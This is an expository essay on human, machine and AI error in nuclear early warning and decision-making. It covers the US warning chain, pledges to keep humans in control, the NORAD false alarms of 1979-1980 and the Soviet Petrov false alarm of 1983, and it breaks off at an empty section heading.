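# Human error, AI error and human-machine teams in nuclear decision-making

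## How a warning becomes a nuclear decision, and where errors enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state detects a nuclear attack and orders or withholds the use of its own weapons. American doctrine holds NC3 to an "always/never" standard, under which the weapons must always work as the president orders and must never be usable without that order. A government may start a nuclear war by accident if it believes a false report of attack, or lose its forces or capital city before it can respond if it dismisses a true one.

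People and machines have both made mistakes in nuclear warning for as long as warning systems have existed. Engineers have long asked whether a person working with a machine makes fewer mistakes than either would alone, and the question has become pressing as armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). There have been so few real nuclear decisions that they provide almost no evidence, so researchers have to reason from false alarms, cases in which air-defence crews shot down the wrong aircraft, laboratory experiments and simulated crises. How well this evidence applies to nuclear decisions depends on how closely it resembles the process by which a warning reaches a head of state.

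### From the sensor to the president

The public record is most complete for the United States. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives enough detail to trace a warning through most of the American system.

The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) would probably give the first indication of a launch by detecting the infrared glow of a rising missile's exhaust. Software at a processing centre on the ground then has to separate rocket plumes from other hot or bright objects in view. Once the missiles have climbed above the horizon, large radars can detect them too. Radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in England cover the polar routes, and two more in Massachusetts and California face the oceans from which submarines might fire. Errors at this stage can come from a faulty sensor, the software that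 interprets its signal, or an intruder in the network.

A duty crew judges whether the processed report is credible. The officers may know things the software does not use, such as the state of relations with the other country or a test launch announced for that morning. They may also be tired, badly trained or new to the equipment.

If the crew cannot dismiss the report, it goes to a series of secure conference calls. These link the command centre in the Pentagon, US Strategic Command (the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces), the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary of Defense and the president. Participants in the early calls assess the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference is held to confirm the details and work through possible responses. Each call follows a script, so that people pass on the essential facts quickly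 and somebody records the decisions. The script cannot correct a wrong fact that someone reports. A report may also well sound more certain at the top of the chain than at the bottom.

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps on or near him. He can choose a strike option that planners prepared in advance or one they have adapted to the crisis. The Pentagon command centre then sends the order to the forces in short encrypted messages, using several routes at once.

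According to Hays, an intercontinental attack may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and missiles from submarines, regional missiles and hypersonic weapons may leave only minutes. That time must cover detection, assessment, the conferences, the president's choice and the transmission of the order, and Hays does not divide it among these steps. A crew that spends three minutes on a doubtful track therefore leaves three minutes less for everyone above it in the chain.

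The harm a mistake can do depends on how the government plans to act on a warning. Hays lists three options for the United States: retaliate once the warning is unambiguous, wait for the first nuclear detonations, or wait until the attack is over. Only the first depends entirely on the sensors. American plans contain elements of all three, and the government deliberately leaves its preference unclear. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders in some scenarios would have days or weeks to deliberate, rather than minutes. He regards the decision as the end of a long process that draws on many systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

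### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

The main technical safeguard against a false report is dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors relying on different physics should both indicate an attack before commanders treat it as confirmed. For example, an infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects reflected radio waves. A fire can trigger a false satellite warning, but it does not return a radar echo that looks like a missile in flight.

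An example with invented figures shows the rule's strength and its weakness. Suppose that on any given day the satellites have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false report, and the radars have the same chance. If the causes are independent, the chance of both producing one on the same day is 1 in a million. Now suppose that one in ten satellite false alarms comes from a fault that also corrupts the radar report, such as a software error where the two data streams meet. The chance of a false confirmation rises to about 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundred times higher, even though each sensor's own false-alarm rate is unchanged.

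Statisticians call errors correlated when two judges are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. This can happen with people as well as sensors. An officer who relies only on the same data as the software adds much less protection than a second observer with separate data.

Applied strictly, the rule also increases the chance of missing a real attack. If each type of sensor detects 99 out of 100 real attacks, and their failures are independent, both will detect only about 98. Confirmation also takes longer, because the radar report comes later, and it requires two working sensors that can observe the same missile. Hays notes that the United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which left its territory more exposed to attack from that direction. If a satellite reported a missile from the south, there might be no radar to confirm or contradict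 the report.

SBIRS went through a formal certification meant to keep ambiguity and error out of the nuclear chain. The Pentagon is now adding larger numbers of satellites of mixed quality, many of which lack that certification. Hays accepts that a SBIRS report alone might justify waking the president, but he leaves open how much weight a crew should give the lower-quality sensors.

### Names for the errors

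Several terms in research on people and automation sound alike but mean different things. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | Nuclear illustration |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A report of an attack that is not happening | Warning software classes a pipeline fire as a missile launch |
| Missed attack | A failure to report or recognise an attack that is happening | A crew dismisses a true satellite report as a glitch |
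| Omission error | Failing to act because the automated system gave no alert | An operator notices odd radar tracks but stays silent because the warning display is blank |
| Commission error | Acting on wrong advice from the automated system | An officer confirms an attack on the software's word although the radars show nothing |
| Automation bias | Relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants | After many smooth exercises, a crew stops comparing the software's verdict with the radar picture |
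| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting automated advice that is more reliable than one's own judgement | After one well-known false alarm, officers ignore a detector that outperforms them |
| Human-machine team | Any arrangement in which a person and an automated system both contribute to one judgement | Software scores each track and an officer decides whether to call a conference |

A false alarm does not always lead to a commission error, because the officer may reject it. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies across many decisions, so a single case can rarely prove either. In 1983 a Soviet duty officer correctly disbelieved a satellite warning, but if the missiles had been real, the same disbelief would have meant missing an attack. Judging whether he relied on the machine too little or too much would require knowing how often the machine was correct.

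Judging whether a warning is real also requires the base rate, which is how often nuclear attacks happen. No state has ever launched a nuclear missile at another. Even a very good detector will therefore produce mostly false alarms in peacetime, because there are so many days without an attack on which it can go wrong. An attack is more likely in a severe crisis, but nobody can say precisely how much more likely.

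### Rules, classifiers and language models

"AI" covers several technologies with different weaknesses. The oldest automation in warning systems is rule-based software, which is not AI in the current sense. It follows instructions written by engineers, for example to raise an alert when more than a set number of tracks appear from a given region. It fails when the input is false or when events take a form its designers did not foresee. Given the same input, it will fail in the same way again, which at least helps investigators find the fault.

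A machine-learning classifier learns its own criteria from examples labelled by people. It might sort infrared signals into "missile" and "not missile" and attach a score to each answer. No recordings of a mass nuclear attack exist, so developers must train it on test flights, space launches and simulations. When live data differ from those examples, the classifier can give a wrong answer with a high score, and engineers may struggle to explain why. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, a danger Hays includes in his scenario of a crisis before a first strike.

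Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text and produce text. They are most likely to be used to summarize intelligence or draft military options, rather than to interpret sensor data directly. They can state an invented fact fluently (a "hallucination"), and rewording a question can change their answer. The resulting error appears in a reasoned paragraph, whereas a classifier would produce a label and a number. A second radar does not protect against this kind of error. If a morning briefing wrongly says that an adversary has dispersed its missiles, officers may read an ambiguous signal that afternoon as the start of an attack.

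For this reason, Shanahan considers language models the more immediate and underestimated risk. In September 2025 he judged even the most advanced models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, so that judgement needs retesting. His point about how such errors reach nuclear decisions does not depend on how good the models are.

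### What is publicly known about AI in nuclear systems

Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems, such as surveillance, conventional weapons and intelligence networks. Leaders might then act on information without knowing that AI had shaped it.

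The first half of that assessment seems to conflict with what the US military has told Congress. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, testified that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decision-making. According to Hays, he also spoke of opportunities to move towards adopting machine learning in the "nuclear systems architecture". This suggests that the military intends to use AI inside NC3, even if it does not intend to let AI order a launch. Hays also reports that designers of the next generation of protected communications satellites, due by the 2030s, are leaving room for AI.

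By October 2026, Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, had described AI as already creeping into early warning and reconnaissance. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". He named no country or system in those remarks.

The direction is fairly clear, but these accounts do not establish which warning tasks, if any, a learned model now performs in any nuclear-armed state, how often it errs, or what its operators see when its output is uncertain. Secrecy is part of the reason, as the American directives on certifying NC3 equipment are classified. Proponents expect AI to reduce human error, and Hays thinks that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave more time for discussion among more people. Outsiders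 have no operational figures to check either claim.

### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. These promises differ in how much of the chain from warning to decision they cover.

The broadest commitment to human control predates the current concern with AI. In a 2022 working paper for the UN, Britain, France and the United States committed to maintaining human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" means that the commitment covers warning as well as launch. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI, and that similar language appeared in a draft of the US State Department's declaration on responsible military AI but not in the final version. Cotton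 used nearly the same wording in 2025 and applied it to AI.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House text carried in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement was the two countries' first joint step on nuclear arms and AI, and it is not binding. It covers only that decision, so a president who approved a strike because of a mistaken AI assessment would still comply with it.

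Congress included a statement of policy in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". In the passage Hays quotes, those safeguards cover the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's order requires "positive human actions". They do not cover how a warning centre should treat an AI assessment.

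The most specific UN text is General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including any that use AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines confirming that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to explain how they put this into practice. The preamble mentions hallucinations, automation bias and shortened response times.

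The states with nuclear weapons did not support the resolution, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained, which puts China among the abstainers. Britain and France voted against the resolution even though its preamble cites their own policy of human control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to Washington's objection to a companion resolution on military AI, which the US delegation saw as a step towards centralised global control of the technology.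 General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

Diplomacy continued through 2026 without producing firmer rules. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a June meeting of UN members in Geneva as the first UN gathering on military AI. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans* reports that India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

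Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a television interview the next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders shared the position that "no major military operation" should start "without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but "major" and "involved" are open to broad interpretation, and Bessent's reported remarks do not mention nuclear warning. The Chinese account is even less specific. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November,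 neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

All these texts call for a person with authority, but none of the wording quoted here sets a minimum time for that person to think, requires a source of information separate from the machine's, or requires anyone to measure how often the person catches the machine's mistakes. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds still counts as in the loop. Whether that officer makes a wrong launch less likely is an empirical matter that depends on the answers to three questions.

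- Comparability: can human and machine errors go on one scale, when the event that matters most has never happened and a false alarm and a missed attack do such different harm?
- Team reliability: does a person with a machine err less than the person alone, and less than the better of the two alone?
- Self-correction: can people and machines detect, diagnose and repair their own errors, and can they do it before the decision is final?

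## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Between October 1979 and June 1980, the American warning system raised several false alarms of attack. Congress investigated soon afterwards, and declassified memoranda now supply much of the remaining detail, so how people caught these errors is unusually well documented.

The computers involved belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. They gathered reports from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the command centre in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland that could take over from the Pentagon.

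### The official counts

The best figures come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated for the Armed Services Committee. Duty officers held 1,544 routine "missile display conferences" in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. These dealt with harmless events, such as a change in a sensor's position or a heat source that resembled a rocket plume. Officers held another 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, over detections that might have been threats to North America.

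Only four cases in those eighteen months reached the next level, the threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officials such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third level, the missile attack conference that includes the president, had never taken place. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). That is probably a mistake, because the alarm stayed below that level according to a White House memo written the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

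These counts of meetings do not show how often equipment faults produced false warnings of an attack. NORAD kept no records of such faults before June 1980. Its spokesmen told the senators that the faults might happen two or three times a year.

Two of the four serious cases began with a real object in the sky. In one of them, on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported with high confidence a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at four in the morning. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have started a further call that included him and the defense secretary. The officer did not do so because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted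 time of impact was passing. Odom found it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.

Hart and Goldwater attribute that alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. But two days after the event, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was undetermined and that further investigation had made an object falling out of orbit seem less likely. The software was also supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles.

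In the other case, in March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four real missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as troop training. The range of possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

Radars had produced this kind of error from the start. In October 1960 the new warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported dozens of incoming missiles. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, for the claim that NORAD went to its highest alert before officers recognised the moonrise.

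### November 1979: a test scenario on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The data came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning computers. The system automatically sent the warning to the other command posts, as designed.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memorandum, which Odom (1979) forwarded for him to read in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the display was false, but inconsistencies appeared there after about a minute. SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, without NORAD's processing, and officers there noticed inconsistencies within sixty seconds. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the working radars detected none of the 200 reported missiles.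 By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. A later National Security Archive posting reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD reached its conclusion after eight minutes.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without the president. Accounts conflict on what missile and bomber crews did in those minutes. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, while according to a New York Times report cited by Gulf News, missile bases went on a "low level alert". Brown had the best access to the commands' records, but he was also writing to reassure, and he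 ended his memo with points to stress to Congress and the press. The public documents do not settle what the missile crews did.

The best-known story about the false alarms comes from Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defense secretary. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, quotes his memoir. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report an attack by about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates blames exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, but the hour and the numbers fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 at least as well. On either date, officers at the command posts had serious doubts within minutes,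 but if Gates's account is right, Brzezinski heard about the alarm before he heard about those doubts.

Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion and says that software for testing NORAD's new computers had "inexplicably" transferred a simulated attack to the regular warning display. NORAD's review board investigated for four months. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), then wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not reproduce the precise failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

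### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

Seven months later, a hardware fault produced the false data. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent integrated circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, so each command post could see a different attack.

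The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command post's showed 9,000. Nobody took alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The 3 June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. and lasted much longer. The times below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter.

| Minutes after first false display | Event on 3 June 1980 |
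|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, apparently from the northern warning radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Between 12 and 32 | The display shows 220 missiles as having already landed; the duty officer moves to a threat assessment conference; NORAD reports no attack |
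| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC first telephoned NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch. NORAD's screens received their data by a different route from the outgoing messages, so the false numbers never appeared on them. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were seeing different things. The last two clues depended on how crude the fault was. If it had shown every post the same steadily growing attack, the only clue would have been that the sensors showed nothing.

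In a second memo to Carter, *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) said that the right people recognised the false indication within two or three minutes. Ending the alarm still took half an hour. The Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the matter by telling everyone that there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically triggered other precautions. As a result, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

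On the afternoon of 6 June the false warnings returned. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6 and the alternate command post's 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. Hart and Goldwater explain that NORAD had been running the live system in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. The November alarm had also come from testing on the live system. Engineers had installed a software interrupt to block false data, but it failed.

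### Whether "machine error" is the right name

In November the computers handled the data they received largely as intended. The fault lay in allowing test data near them. NORAD's staff had seen the danger and asked for a separate computer for testing, but they later told Senator Hart that the request failed for "lack of funds". Nobody established exactly how the test scenario reached the live display, but people had made the decisions that allowed it to. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made a similar point in a message that Vance (1979), the secretary of state, forwarded to Carter. Brezhnev wrote that American officials were now blaming a computer fault, but that "appropriate decisions were made by people".

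The June 1980 alarm is closer to a "machine error", because a component did fail. A faulty chip put a two in place of a zero. This could produce a false attack warning because engineers had given a routine line test the same format as an attack warning, and because no software compared the outgoing message with what the warning computer had concluded. NORAD also had no display of what the other command posts were receiving. Crews at the command posts recognised the warning as false. GAO attributed the failures of both years to procedural errors and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages, which seems a fairer description than "machine error" or "human error" alone.

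The distinction also limits how far these cases apply to AI. Neither alarm came from software misinterpreting real sensor data, which is how a machine-learning classifier would normally fail. Thule and Mount Hebo are closer parallels because the systems there misinterpreted real signals, at Mount Hebo with "high confidence". Crews caught the November and June errors by comparing NORAD's processed warning with less processed data from the sensors. This check may not carry over to AI, because crews could not make the comparison if a system merged everything into one assessment and showed only that.

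### What NORAD repaired

Within twelve days of the November alarm, Brown had assured the White House that NORAD had "eliminated" the chance of a repetition by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer without advance coordination and warning. This safeguard relied on people following the rule. A stronger one was a separate test facility in Colorado Springs, which copied the functions of the live system but had no electrical connection to it. GAO put its cost at $16 million. Officials approved the facility in under two months, when such requests normally took 12 to 18, but it did not begin operating until 29 September 1980, after the June false alarms.

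After the June alarms, NORAD switched to its backup computer, which used different hardware and software, and accepted the loss of some displays for detailed attack assessment. It then made several lasting changes.

- Line tests no longer looked like attack warnings, so a corrupted test could not easily be read as one.
- New software followed each message through its preparation, and added error-checking codes let the equipment detect corrupted data.
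- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other posts, and an alarm sounded if an attack message went out.
- SAC's duty officer, who had previously alerted the bombers at any sign of attack, now had under most conditions to compare NORAD's report with data direct from the sensors first.

The change of format and the separate test facility dealt with whole classes of faults. After the format change, a failure of any component in the line-test equipment was much less likely to produce a phantom attack. Replacing only the 46-cent chip would have fixed a single fault, and even that was uncertain, because NORAD could not later make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, as Brown told a surprised Carter in July.

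These changes did not address errors in the sensors or in the interpretation of their signals. GAO thought that radar errors like the one at Mount Hebo could recur, because no system could cover every exception. Brown warned Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated malfunction. When GAO reviewed the system again in 1985, it found that NORAD had addressed the faults behind the earlier false reports but that false events "have not stopped". NORAD's computers and those of other commands still did not process data identically, which could give two posts different pictures of the same event.

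Asking SAC to check first also slightly increases the risk from a real attack, because bombers survive a submarine attack only if they take off within minutes, and a duty officer who pauses to compare displays uses some of that time. The investigators worried about this kind of error. Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real alarm "to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater noted an "air of confusion" after the crews had recognised the data as false on 3 June, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that came just after the false alarm.

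### Sagan, Perrow and the high-reliability school

Brown and the two senators were mostly reassured, concluding that the machines had made errors and people had corrected them. Brown said in November that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed this conclusion in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, whose case studies include the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

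Sagan built on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Perrow looked for interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and tight coupling, where one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. NORAD had both, since a fault in a line test could look like an attack, and SAC's crews were on their way to their aircraft within two minutes.

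Engineers usually answer such worries with redundancy, meaning spare components and independent checks. Sagan argued that redundancy can itself cause accidents. A backup adds complexity, may fail along with the part it backs up, and can hide faults that operators would otherwise notice. People may also take greater risks because they feel protected. The June alarms illustrate his argument, since the false warnings came from the line-test messages that NORAD sent to make sure a real warning would get through.

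Sagan also doubted that organisations learn from near-accidents. The causes are often unclear, and the people who report an error may be the ones who would be punished for it. Secrecy keeps other parts of the organisation from hearing about it, and leaders have reasons to present a narrow escape as proof that the safeguards work. He found that test data had been mistaken for an attack during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as it was again in 1979. Operators at a radar in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba just as a satellite came into view, and they reported a real launch towards Florida.

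The opposing school, high-reliability theory, grew out of fieldwork by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others on aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power systems. They found organisations that ran dangerous operations for years with remarkably few serious accidents. Their leaders put safety first, trained people constantly, let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, and had people as well as machines checking each other. In 1994 La Porte replied that Sagan had set up a straw man. He said the researchers had described how certain organisations achieved good safety records and had never promised that good management could prevent every accident.

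The NORAD documents partly support both sides. In support of the high reliability view, direct sensor lines gave crews an independent check, officers used it quickly, and NORAD learned some lessons, launching ten fighters in November but none in June. Overall, though, the evidence on learning better supports Sagan. GAO had criticised the computer programme in 1978, and later noted that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979 without effective action on its recommendations. The November alarm followed two months later. NORAD got the test facility its staff had wanted only after false alarms had made headlines around the world. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in November 1979 that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

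Sources agree less about how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the June incidents brought the country close to nuclear war, and many further steps did lie between starting bomber engines and ordering an attack. In its 1985 testimony, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, since a premature reaction could mean launching bombers so that they would survive, which is well short of attacking anyone.

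Sagan worried about what would have happened in worse circumstances, for example if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test. According to official counts, the sensors produced a possibly threatening detection about once every 63 hours in the first half of 1980. If these came at random, the chance of one beginning during a half-hour false alarm was roughly 0.8%. The chance of at least one such coincidence would grow with each false alarm, and in a crisis the detections might well come more often. The crews of November and June never had to decide what to do when a sensor seemed to confirm the false warning on their screens.

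## The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The American crews of 1979 and 1980 identified false warnings by checking them against satellite and radar data. In 1983 a Soviet crew received a false warning from the satellites themselves. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the shift commander, judged that no attack was under way.

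Petrov was right that the alarm was false, and writers on military AI often cite him as a reason to keep a human in the loop. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says he "saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation". Pavel Podvig, an arms-control researcher who has written about the Soviet warning system, agrees that Petrov judged well but doubts that the world was in danger that night.

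### Sunlight that looked like missiles

The satellite system was called Oko ("eye"). American warning satellites look down on the whole Earth, but Oko's looked sideways at its edge. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that, from this angle, a missile would stand out against black space once it had climbed five or ten miles. The sideways view also guarded against false alarms, because sunlight reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through a lot of air, which normally dimmed it.

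Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out why this protection failed. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up, near the top of its orbit. Just as the alarm sounded, the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay directly between the satellite and the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox, high clouds in that position could reflect it straight at the satellite like a mirror, with little air above them to absorb it. The glare resembled the glow of a missile's exhaust, and the count of missiles rose to five as one cloud after another caught the light.

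The three scientists call their suggestion of clouds over Malmstrom a "guess", though later events fit it. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic so that it could always view the American missile fields from a second angle. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) also notes that the alarm was later attributed to software that could not handle the sun's reflections. However, a semi-official Russian history dates the episode to July 1983, when the equinox explanation would not work. Podvig thinks the date may be a mistake.

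Oko already had a poor record. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each Oko satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. According to Podvig, the military nevertheless put the system on combat duty in 1982. But Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general quoted in PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), maintains that it was still being tested and was not yet connected to the system for controlling nuclear forces.

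### Petrov's duty and his reasons

Petrov's bunker, Serpukhov-15, lay about 70 km south-west of Moscow. Petrov was more of an engineer than a typical line officer, according to the Sun Journal, and had worked on the satellite system. When the alarm sounded, 80 technicians and 40 officers looked up at his command post. Imbrie and Buchanan write in *Hitting the Books* that the screen first showed the word "launch" and changed to "missile strike" as the count rose, and that the computer reported the attack with its highest level of confidence.

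Accounts of Petrov's duty differ. Forden and colleagues write that his centre had to validate satellite warnings before forwarding them to the main warning command. According to PIR Center, he had to report any alarm to that command, whose staff would check it against other sensors, and analysing the situation was not his job. In both accounts, he had no power to launch missiles.

PIR Center quotes Petrov telling the Russian news agency TASS that he telephoned his command after two minutes to say that the alarm was false and the computer had failed. Podvig writes in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), on the website Russian strategic nuclear forces, that the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically. Petrov's superiors therefore probably had the alarm already, and he gave them his opinion that it was wrong. In the popular story, by contrast, Petrov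 kept the alarm to himself, and Forden also writes that he refused to pass it on.

RFE/RL and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* report the same three reasons for that opinion. Petrov thought five missiles were far too few for a real attack, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The number of missiles mattered most to him. Forden quotes him as saying, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

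Radar could not have helped Petrov in the first few minutes. By Forden and colleagues' figures, the radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so a radar would first detect a missile roughly 15 minutes after the satellites did. If Petrov telephoned after two minutes, the lack of radar detections was not yet evidence of a false alarm, because the radars would not have detected a real attack by then either. It could have supported his judgement only later. The Soviet Union also had over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere and can in principle detect a launch much sooner, but Podvig found that they never worked well enough to play a significant part.

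Petrov might have had another way to check the alarm. The satellites carried smaller telescopes, and operators in the bunker could watch the pictures. PIR Center points out that he said in some interviews that it helped that these operators saw no missiles, but in others he said he was forbidden to use their information.

Sources other than Petrov attest to the false alarm itself. Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence units, first described it publicly in 1993, and the semi-official history records a "stern conversation" about it between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. But accounts of Petrov's reasons, the order in which they occurred to him and much of the scene in the bunker rely on interviews he gave years later. PIR Center takes the inconsistencies in these interviews as signs that he embellished. Podvig sees "absolutely no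 reason to doubt" his account, and recommends David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on an interview with Petrov and other material, as the best description of the night. Podvig acknowledges that he helped Hoffman with some of that material. The inconsistencies do not affect the main point, that Petrov called the alarm false and gave the small number of missiles as his reason, but they make it unwise to reconstruct his thinking minute by minute.

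### What his superiors would have needed

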